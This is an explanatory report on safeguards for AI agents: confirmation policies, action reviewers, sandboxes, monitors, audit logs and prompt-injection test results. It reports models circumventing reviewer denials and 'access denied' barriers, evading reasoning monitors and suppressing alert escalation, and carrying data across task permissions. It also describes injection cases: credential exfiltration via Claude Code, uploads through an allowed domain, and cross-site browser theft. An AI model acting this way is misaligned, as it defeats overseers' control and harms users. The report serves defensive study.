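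OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) describes an agent that combined Operator's browser with research tools, a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI expanded Operator's controls and limited the terminal's network access, because the agent could now cause harm by running code, without clicking anything.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a written policy on when the agent must pause for approval. OpenAI provides this policy as instructions and trains the model to follow it. This is weaker than a check that software enforces, because the model may mistake a payment for a routine step.

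In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Auto-review adds a check outside the working model. Before the agent can run certain commands outside its sandbox, a second model assesses whether they are safe. If it blocks a command, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction not to try anything substantively similar.

That message works only if the agent respects it. In a test that began just after a denial, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs. Most of these attempts repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs the agent exploited gaps that OpenAI had deliberately left in the setup. Astra never tried to bypass the decision, but in 19% of runs it sought a way around barriers in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. Sol did so in 64% of runs. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but they show why an on-screen warning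 can't adequately replace software that blocks the action.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes classifiers that monitor Astra's tool use by checking both its reasoning and its actions, and that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the paused action, but in the API, the service developers use to access the model, the task ends.

Detecting a problem and responding to it are separate steps. OpenAI's production system gives each problem a priority, and the highest one pages the security team. In tests of its always-on agents, called dots, OpenAI had the model try to evade monitoring. A sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught nearly every attempt, but the model sometimes kept the production system from assigning the highest priority, so an attempt could be logged without the security team being paged.

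OpenAI released dots in late September 2026, so they are close counterparts to Duet. Since the user isn't watching, Operator's rule about staying at the screen no longer fits. The agent must also track what it may do across many tasks. In one test, dots completed an initial task, several related ones, and then a final task, with permissions that often changed without an explicit announcement. Reviewers flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. There were no severe breaches. An action checker for such an agent would need a running record of permissions like MobileGrail's.

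OpenAI adapted Auto-review to dots and tested it on 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories. It generally worked well but did slightly worse when the user's authorisation was ambiguous, which is also when the working model is most likely to misjudge whether it needs approval.

OpenAI's current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment training, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, so the company appears to still use the general arrangement it introduced with GPT-6. Its reasoning monitors have probably become less reliable, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading them in some tests. Mowshowitz (2026) highlights this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

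### Google's and Microsoft's designs

Google's Chrome security team described its browser agent's safeguards in December 2025. A Gemini model reads the page and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw page content, so text an attacker puts on the page can't reach it directly.

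DeAction, the research checker that reads the agent's screen, approved opening ten terminals because a doctored document called for them. Chrome's critic would not have read that document, but it also has less evidence for spotting a mismatch between the working model's description of an action and the page. If the model reported a click on "Continue" when the button submitted a payment, the critic might not be able to tell.

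Chrome also restricts the sites an agent can use for a task. It keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The component that approves additions to these lists doesn't read untrusted pages, so a hijacked agent can't simply carry data from the user's email to an unrelated site. Attacks that stay within an approved site, such as a false review in a shop, are still possible. Chrome adds a classifier that looks for injections, and it requires the user's confirmation before purchases and other sensitive steps.

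In October 2025, Google introduced a Gemini computer-use model for developers who build their own agents, with a safety service that assesses each proposed action and can mark it as needing confirmation. The developer's software must then show the request to a person and hold the action until that person replies, so part of the safeguard depends on code that Google doesn't write. Montti (2026) reported in *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer* that by June 2026 Gemini could also control a user's computer, so the Chrome design from 2025 may not describe all of Google's current agents.

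Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from May 2025, is more modular. An orchestrator drafts a plan, which the user can review and edit before other agents browse, write code or handle files. The user can also take over the browser midway, and the system requests approval before actions that may be irreversible. But the plan's steps are in ordinary language and let the browsing agent choose its clicks, so the plan doesn't give the guarantee that isolated planning does.

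By contrast, Fara-7B, which Microsoft released in November 2025, is a small end-to-end model that turns screenshots into actions. Microsoft trained the model itself to stop at "critical points", where the next step needs the user's personal data or consent, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Magentic-UI can run Fara inside its own interface, which adds a safety layer outside the model.

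The table lists the main documented checks.

| Where the check sits | Claude Duet | OpenAI's GPT-6 agents | Chrome's agent, as of December 2025 | Magentic-UI and Fara-7B, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Trained refusals | Trained refusals; misuse monitors | Trained refusals | Trained refusals in Fara |
| Observation | Defences against injection; browser returns only text and files | Training against injection | Injection classifier; limits on readable sites | Optional list of allowed sites in Magentic-UI |
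| Plan | Task list the user can follow | – | – | User edits and approves Magentic-UI's plan |
| Reasoning or internal activity | – | Classifiers read the reasoning | – | – |
| Proposed action | Intent check; approval card; message classifier; forbidden actions | Confirmation policy; Auto-review for some commands | Critic with a veto; user confirmation | Approval for risky actions; Fara's trained stops |
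| Resulting call | Tokens added outside the model; restricted payment card | Sandbox | Limits on sites where the agent can act | Containers in Magentic-UI |
| Record | Task list; agent identifies itself to websites | Monitoring alerts with priorities | Log of the agent's work | Visible history of steps in Magentic-UI |

Every product has a check on proposed actions, and only Magentic-UI relies much on a plan. The products therefore share a design that places modular checks around an end-to-end model, or something close to it. The checks can use several models without dividing the agent's own decisions among them.

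### How often attacks succeed

Published attack rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, a single injection against an agent working through a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Given 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. Attacks on the same model in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards.

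The figures for the screen also suggest that some tasks are much more vulnerable than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ

This reaches about 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200, but about a fifth of the cases actually withstood all 200. A user therefore can't infer the risk of a particular task from the average.

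Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, including the Opus 5.5 model behind Duet, so these rates don't describe Duet. They do show that a single-attempt rate is a poor measure of risk for a company whose agent will read email from strangers every day.

OpenAI's newer figures are lower. They come from a test using 1,810 injections that Gray Swan, a security company, selected from its public attack contests, covering coding, tools and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no corresponding figure for Astra without safeguards, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from better training and how much from better checks. The rates also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts differ.

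In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of injection attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Put the other way, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. Even so, an agent that met 100 such attacks would have a 19% chance of obeying at least one if the attacks were independent:

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

Most agents won't face 100 attacks of that strength, since an automated attacker wrote them specifically to succeed. But always-on agents read far more outside text than agents that handle one task at a time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reported that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 than attacks typed into a chat.

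OpenAI tested dots against this kind of exposure. Each of 100 runs received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks meant to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, an automated attacker that knew the confirmation policy and the agent's tools repeatedly rewrote one email in response to what the agent did. All 2,638 valid attempts, across 100 chains of attacks, failed.

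With no successes in n independent trials, the true success rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 0.11% for 2,638 attempts. But attempts within a chain build on each other, so the 100 chains may be the better count, which raises the bound to about 3%. The attacker was also a version of GPT-Red, the automated system whose approach OpenAI uses to train its models against injections, so Astra may be especially good at resisting attacks in that style.

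Human testers, who didn't share that style, initially found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and requested confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy, and the problems disappeared in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission. The remaining attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques across several services. Many were hard to reproduce.

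### Who supplies the checks

People who use ChatGPT Work or Duet get the model and its shell together, while developers who use the model through an API get less of the shell. OpenAI's monitoring still applies to API use and can end a task. But the confirmation policy and Auto-review are part of OpenAI's own products, so developers have to write their own equivalents.

The protections a developer would need to replace depend on the model. OpenAI ran several companies' models in a generic scaffold without those protections, on computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke bad behaviour. Unintended harmful outcomes occurred in 2.4% of cases with GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% with Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% with Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the benchmark and one of its own models did best, so other companies' tests might rank the models differently. Still, the range suggests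 that a scaffold adequate for one model could be inadequate for another.

When the weights are open, the only safety checks the developer releases are those trained into the model. Fara's critical points and UI-TARS's CallUser action, which hands control to the user, are both in the weights. If the model fails to stop, nothing else will stop it unless the operator has added a separate check. Someone can also remove these behaviours with further training. Learned caution varies a lot between models. Microsoft reported that Fara refused 82% of its red-team tasks, while UI-TARS-1.5 refused only 4% of the harmful computer tasks in Tian and colleagues' tests.

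A company that runs an open-weight agent therefore has to supply its own safety checks around the model. It would need at least a sandbox, a checker that reviews the model's actions before they run, an approval prompt the model can't answer, and a log the model can't edit. Some of the research prototypes, such as ceLLMate and DeAction, could provide part of this without retraining the model. The company could also attach probes to the model's internal activity.

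This works when the operator wants protection from attackers or from the model's mistakes, but not against misuse, because a person who wants to commit fraud with an open-weight agent can leave out the shell. The only remaining protections are then the model's trained refusals and the defences of the bank or website.

### Do safety checks go stale?

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it detected that its context was nearly full, so engineers had the scaffold reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, which made the resets useless. Agent S3's developers similarly found that their agent improved when they removed a planner.

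A safety check can also become less useful this way. The next table compares two OpenAI models with and without two checks on tasks designed to make mistakes likely.

| Harmful outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
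| Unauthorised transactions, with confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Computer-use benchmark, no Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Computer-use benchmark, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Auto-review prevented 17.7 harmful outcomes per 100 tasks with Sol and only 0.6 with Astra, partly because Astra caused less harm to begin with. It also prevented a smaller share of Astra's harmful outcomes, about 25% compared with 80% for Sol. At 80%, Astra's harm rate would have fallen to about 0.5% instead of 1.8%. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may look reasonable enough that the reviewing model also misses them, though with rates this low, chance could explain some of the difference.

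The confirmation policy shows the same decline, and for Astra it didn't help with every type of harm. Data leaked in 4.3% of the relevant cases without the policy and 4.5% with it. For unauthorised transactions, the policy still prevented more than a third of the harmful outcomes.

Dropping Auto-review for Astra would avoid the interruptions, but these results alone don't justify it, because the tasks measure the model's own errors and a check may matter more when an attacker has misled the model. To find out whether a check has become unnecessary, a developer needs to remove it both under attack and during ordinary work.

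Safety checks can also become outdated by growing too weak. A context reset that no longer helps only wastes some time, but a check that relies on a model's limitations stops protecting anyone once the model overcomes them, and the developer may not notice until something goes wrong. Reasoning monitors are one such check, since they work best when a model has to write out its plans.

Anthropic's hosted agents originally ran generated code in the same container as their access tokens, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain the tokens and start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the tokens to where the generated code can't reach them, rather than giving each token narrow permissions. Anthropic points out that narrow permissions assume Claude can't do much with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Duet also keeps credentials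 out of reach of generated code.

This check is less likely to become outdated because it restricts what the agent can reach, however clever the agent is. The same is true of Duet's ban on bank transfers, Chrome's limits on sites and a payment card with a fixed maximum. These limits still depend on software without exploitable bugs, which is a stronger assumption now that models are good at finding such bugs. As an agent becomes more trustworthy, a fixed ban also blocks more work that the agent would have done correctly.

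Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. In simple terms,

expected harm = probability of failure × damage

Better training makes harmful outcomes less likely, but the possible damage still grows with the agent's access. Without Auto-review, Astra caused harmful outcomes on OpenAI's computer-use benchmark about one-ninth as often as Sol. If a company then gave Astra access to accounts holding nine times as much money, its expected loss would be about the same as with Sol. Checks that compensate for a model's mistakes can reasonably be relaxed as the model improves, but limits on damage should depend on what the agent can access.

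The structure of Anthropic's hosted agents makes it easier to replace outdated checks. It separates the model and its scaffold from the sandbox where actions run and from the session, an append-only log of events. Every tool has the same basic interface, execute(name, input) → string, so a developer could put a checker there and keep it when the model changes.

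## What usage data, outside tests and incidents show

Most figures that companies publish about their checks come from tests they designed themselves. Evidence from real use is patchier but includes failures nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic gave one of the fullest accounts in May 2026, covering two years of its products. Most of it concerns Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work that runs its code in a virtual machine.

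### Approvals that users stop reading

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed confirmation fatigue, which it calls approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of requests, which is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the approved actions were harmful.

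Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had stopped checking each step and instead intervened when something looked wrong. This kind of oversight works only if the user is watching and can recognise the problem.

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. Because the sandbox limited most of the damage the agent could do, permission prompts fell by 84%.

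*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, suggests that the content of approval prompts matters as well as their number. It examines 290 user reports and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). These prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

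Past approvals are an unreliable guide to which prompts a developer can drop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading approvals as preferences, since people may approve out of habit or because they have a deadline. Refusals don't reliably stop an action, because an agent may look for another way to do it.

Sending more actions to a person can even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing people. In simplified form,

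share of harmful actions stopped = e × d(n)

where e is the share of harmful actions that the system sends to the reviewer and d(n) is the chance that the reviewer catches one when there are n requests a day. Suppose one policy sends 20 requests that include 80% of the harmful actions, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. It stops 72%. A stricter policy sends 200 requests that include every harmful action, but the tired reviewer catches only half, so it stops 50%. These numbers are invented, and the real shape of d(n) for people supervising agents is unknown.

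According to the review *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an automatic reviewer that the user may have little control over. Anthropic's version, auto mode, catches about 83% of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user wanted) and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If its errors were independent, a run of 30 harmless commands would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 88% for DeAction on the same assumption. If 1% of commands were overeager, about two-thirds of auto mode's flags would be correct.

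Auto mode lets through about one in six overeager actions. The action checker judges whether an action is reasonable, so it can approve a plausible mistake. Anthropic therefore treats the checker as one layer inside a sandbox. If the checker misses a command that would send data to an unknown address, the sandbox can still block the connection.

### Failures that approval could not stop

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful request into Claude Code. Most of the request looked like ordinary work, but one step told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same request, so the result doesn't estimate how often such tricks work in general.

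The defences failed because they check actions against what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Isolated planning wouldn't have helped, since the planner treats the user's request as trusted input and would have included the theft in the plan. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft. Regardless of anyone's intentions, a network rule could have blocked the outside address, and a file rule could have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach.

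An outside researcher showed that a network rule can fail too. The rule allowed Cowork to contact Anthropic's servers because it needs them to function. A malicious file in the user's folder got Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The rule didn't block the upload because it checked only the destination address.

An action checker might have noticed that the user hadn't requested an upload, and a filter might have caught the instructions in the file before Claude read them. Anthropic chose a firmer fix at the network call. Software inside the virtual machine now lets a request through only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers. Anthropic now regards approving an address as giving permission to use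 everything that address offers.

Claude Code also had three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the program read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could start a command. The approval prompt worked, but it appeared too late. Anthropic fixed this by waiting for the user's answer before using the settings. A sandbox that started before the program read the folder could also have limited the damage.

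The standard isolation software Anthropic used worked in all of these cases, and only the parts its engineers had built themselves failed. This is discouraging for companies that have to build their own checks around an open-weight agent.

### From commands to clicks

Approval fatigue probably affects screen agents too, because a task on a screen has many small steps and a request to click at certain coordinates is even harder to judge than a command. Prompts are easier to judge when they name the payment or the recipient, as Duet's do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which overseeing screen agents helped people avoid manipulative websites but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. It also cites research that found people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them.

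Sandboxing is less useful for screen agents than for coding agents. A coding agent can do much of its work in one folder with the network off, but an agent that pays invoices needs the internet and a logged-in bank account. A virtual machine protects the bookkeeper's computer but not the money in that account. Sandboxing is therefore unlikely to remove 84% of a screen agent's permission prompts. The 83% and 0.4% figures may not apply to screen agents either, because auto mode checks commands rather than clicks.

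The problem with approved addresses is likely to be worse on the web. Almost any useful site has a comment box, a form or a file-sharing button that can send data out, and an agent allowed to use the site can usually use all of them.

### Seven browsers and the walls between sites

Ordinary browsers prevent one website from reading another through the same-origin policy. An origin consists of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port, and a script on page a can read page b only if

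origin(a) = origin(b)

Without the browser's same-origin policy, a malicious page in one tab could read a bank account open in another. But the policy applies to scripts, and an agent that reads pages as a user does can take text from one site and type it into another without any script reading across sites.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents. The University of Washington researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, using their own accounts and test websites. In one test, a page from one site appeared in a frame on another site's page, as advertisements often do.

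| Agent | Read the frame from another site | Read a password shown as dots | Typed text at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
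| Brave Leo and Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four browsers could both read across sites and type what they had read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete data theft only on Atlas, where it worked in both directions between a frame and the page around it. Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet met the conditions for the same attack, but their models refused the researchers' simple injections, which weren't meant to be strong. In these three browsers, the separation between sites now depends entirely on the model's resistance to injection.

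The safer agents were also less useful. Firefox passed the model little more than the text of the outer page, and neither Firefox nor Edge could act on a page. Edge was cautious about frames but read other open tabs without asking. Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their saved history, so a false phone number from a phishing page could later reappear as a bank's real number.

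Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully to the findings, according to the paper. OpenAI declined the report for lacking a complete injection attack, although the researchers describe their Atlas demonstration as a full proof of concept. According to a later University of Washington account, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded. The university also wrote that there is no clear way to solve the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was in the test, partly funded the work.

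No vendor announced a fix for these findings in its reply. OpenAI retired Atlas, which was scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026, according to the company's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. But it moved the agent's browsing into ChatGPT and Codex and presented the change as a product improvement, so the Atlas results don't show whether the findings apply to the replacement.

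Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carried data between sites. In each run, the agent handled private information on one test page and then visited another page that contained an injection. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the private information to the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 92 of 150. Each pair of page types had only three runs, so the totals are more reliable than the results for any one pair.

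The researchers also found leaks that needed no attacker. When the user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarize a page containing a frame from another site and type the summary into that page, it copied private data from the frame every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the pages were separate and had no injection. A check at the point of typing could prevent leaks with or without an attacker if it had a record of where the text came from. Wang and colleagues built one that asks the user before data moves to another site, which stopped the leaks but gives users more prompts to answer.

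Even a check on copied text would miss some leaks. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents in 9,760 sessions and found that their ordinary choices on one site can reveal facts they learned on another. For instance, an agent that has read a pharmacy order might choose different products in a shop. The shop could then infer something about the order, even though the agent copied nothing and no one attacked it.

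### Audits, demonstrations and incident lists

Ordinary settings can cause harm too. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) audited eight commercial agents, including Anthropic's computer-use tool, which controls a whole desktop. They counted only risks that a user wouldn't face in the same browser without the agent, and found 30 vulnerabilities, at least one in each product. Some agents had privacy features switched off, and some filled in sensitive personal details on forms. A few developers said the issues didn't concern them, while others gave the issues their second-highest priority. A monitor looking for injections would miss most of these problems, but a developer can find them by testing the browser before release.

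In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on agents in five browsers. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that one attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. Some vendors issued patches and others called the behaviour intended. Zenity got around one of Perplexity's fixes twice. SecurityWeek describes a test on Atlas in which a block on the final purchase button didn't stop the purchase, because the order went through by another route. The check needed to cover every way of placing an order. A rule on the resulting network request could do that if it recognised both routes.

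In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw that let a browser extension get Claude's desktop agent to run code on the computer. Anthropic is retiring the feature involved. Weizman works for a company that, like Zenity, sells protection against such problems. Weizman and Zenity therefore have a reason to emphasise the danger, but a working demonstration is still good evidence that a failure can happen.

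Demonstrations are poor evidence of how often attacks happen, because calculating a rate requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and demonstrations don't provide it. Incident lists don't either. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes the Zenity demonstration, which was a conference talk, in its entry *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), so not every entry records harm to real users. The list also can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

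We also can't tell from these cases whether end-to-end or modular agents are safer, because the products differ in their models, permissions and browsers. Wang and colleagues held the model constant by running GPT-5.4-mini in several open-source agents. Attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in 32 of 50 combinations of page types with SeeAct, an older agent, and in 21 of 50 with BrowserOS. The software around the model evidently affects how often attacks succeed, but BrowserOS also warns its model about injections, so the difference can't be attributed to how either agent divides its work.

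### When isolation hides the agent

Companies often run security software that watches every program on an employee's computer. When some of them evaluated Cowork, they found that this software couldn't see inside the virtual machine that contained Claude. Their security teams saw only a single process, with no view of the activity within it.

Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork, but it acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A log collected an hour after a theft can help explain it but can't stop it. A developer could instead put a small recorder inside the virtual machine to send events out as they happen. The recorder would need its own narrow channel, another custom component that could fail.

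Even a complete log of calls may be of little use for detecting an attack. Anthropic points out that when a malicious document gets an agent to send data out, the call appears in the log only as successful and authorised. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model reads them. For the doctored Larkfield invoice, the log would accurately record that the bookkeeper's agent paid €1,240 from the right account after the bookkeeper approved the payment, and nothing in the entry would be unusual.

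To find the fraud, an auditor needs to know where the account number came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that agentic browsers record the source of everything the agent reads. A useful record would contain at least the following.

| Entry | What an auditor can learn | For the Larkfield payment |
|---|---|---|
| Screens before and after the action | What the agent had in front of it and what changed | The invoice with the false line, and later the bank's confirmation |
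| Source of each important value | Whether untrusted text supplied it | The account number came from the invoice and doesn't match the supplier records |
| Reasoning text | The agent's stated purpose, which may be incomplete | A remark that the bank details had changed |
| Proposed action | What the agent meant to do | Click "Pay" at (812, 640) |
| Executed action and resulting call | What the software did | A payment order with payee, account and amount |
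| Approval | What the prompt showed, who answered and how quickly | The bookkeeper approved the card after two seconds |
| Check's verdict | What the check received, which version ran and what it decided | The intent check passed the payment without seeing the supplier records |

The proposed and executed actions need separate entries because they can differ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that a user may approve one action while the system carries out another.

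An approval also needs evidence that a person gave it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude for Chrome accepted certain clicks without verifying that they came from the user. In a log, such a click would look like the user's consent. Approvals given through a separate app or a security key would be stronger evidence, though they take the user longer.

The time a user takes to answer an approval request can reveal fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors in the agent's work to test whether the user catches them. If a bookkeeper approves a planted payment to the wrong supplier, the company can learn that the approvals aren't protecting it before it loses any money.

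The agent must not be able to edit this record. One standard method links the entries by

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, rₖ)

where rₖ is the k-th entry and H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If someone outside the company holds a recent fingerprint, the company can't quietly rewrite the earlier entries either. This protects the record from later changes but can't correct an entry that was wrong when the software wrote it.

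End-to-end and modular agents can both keep such a record, but if several companies supply a modular agent's parts, someone has to match their logs step by step.

### The cost of keeping screenshots

Screenshots are the best evidence of what the agent faced, but they record more than the task. Every agent in the University of Washington study saw pages as the logged-in user saw them. A bookkeeper's agent that opens the inbox to find one invoice may also capture a colleague's sick note and a customer's complaint, though neither person has agreed to have their message stored. Text records are risky too, because two of the agents could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

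A store of screenshots from every run would be a valuable target for thieves. It could also mislead the AI systems that help with investigations, because it would contain any malicious text the agent encountered. Anthropic ran into the second problem after its phishing exercise, when staff shared the harmful request in a Slack discussion and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the request.

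Companies can store less by cropping each image to the area around the click, but this leaves out evidence elsewhere on the screen. A crop around the Pay button, for example, wouldn't show the false line on the invoice. Masking passwords and unrelated messages keeps more context, although the masking software will sometimes hide the wrong thing.

It may be better to keep some entries longer than others. The linked record could hold only a fingerprint of each screenshot, with the encrypted image stored separately. The company could then delete the image without breaking the chain, and an auditor could still check any surviving copy against the fingerprint. For the Larkfield payment, the company might delete the images once the supplier confirms that the money arrived, and keep the account number, its source and the approval for as long as it keeps its accounting records.
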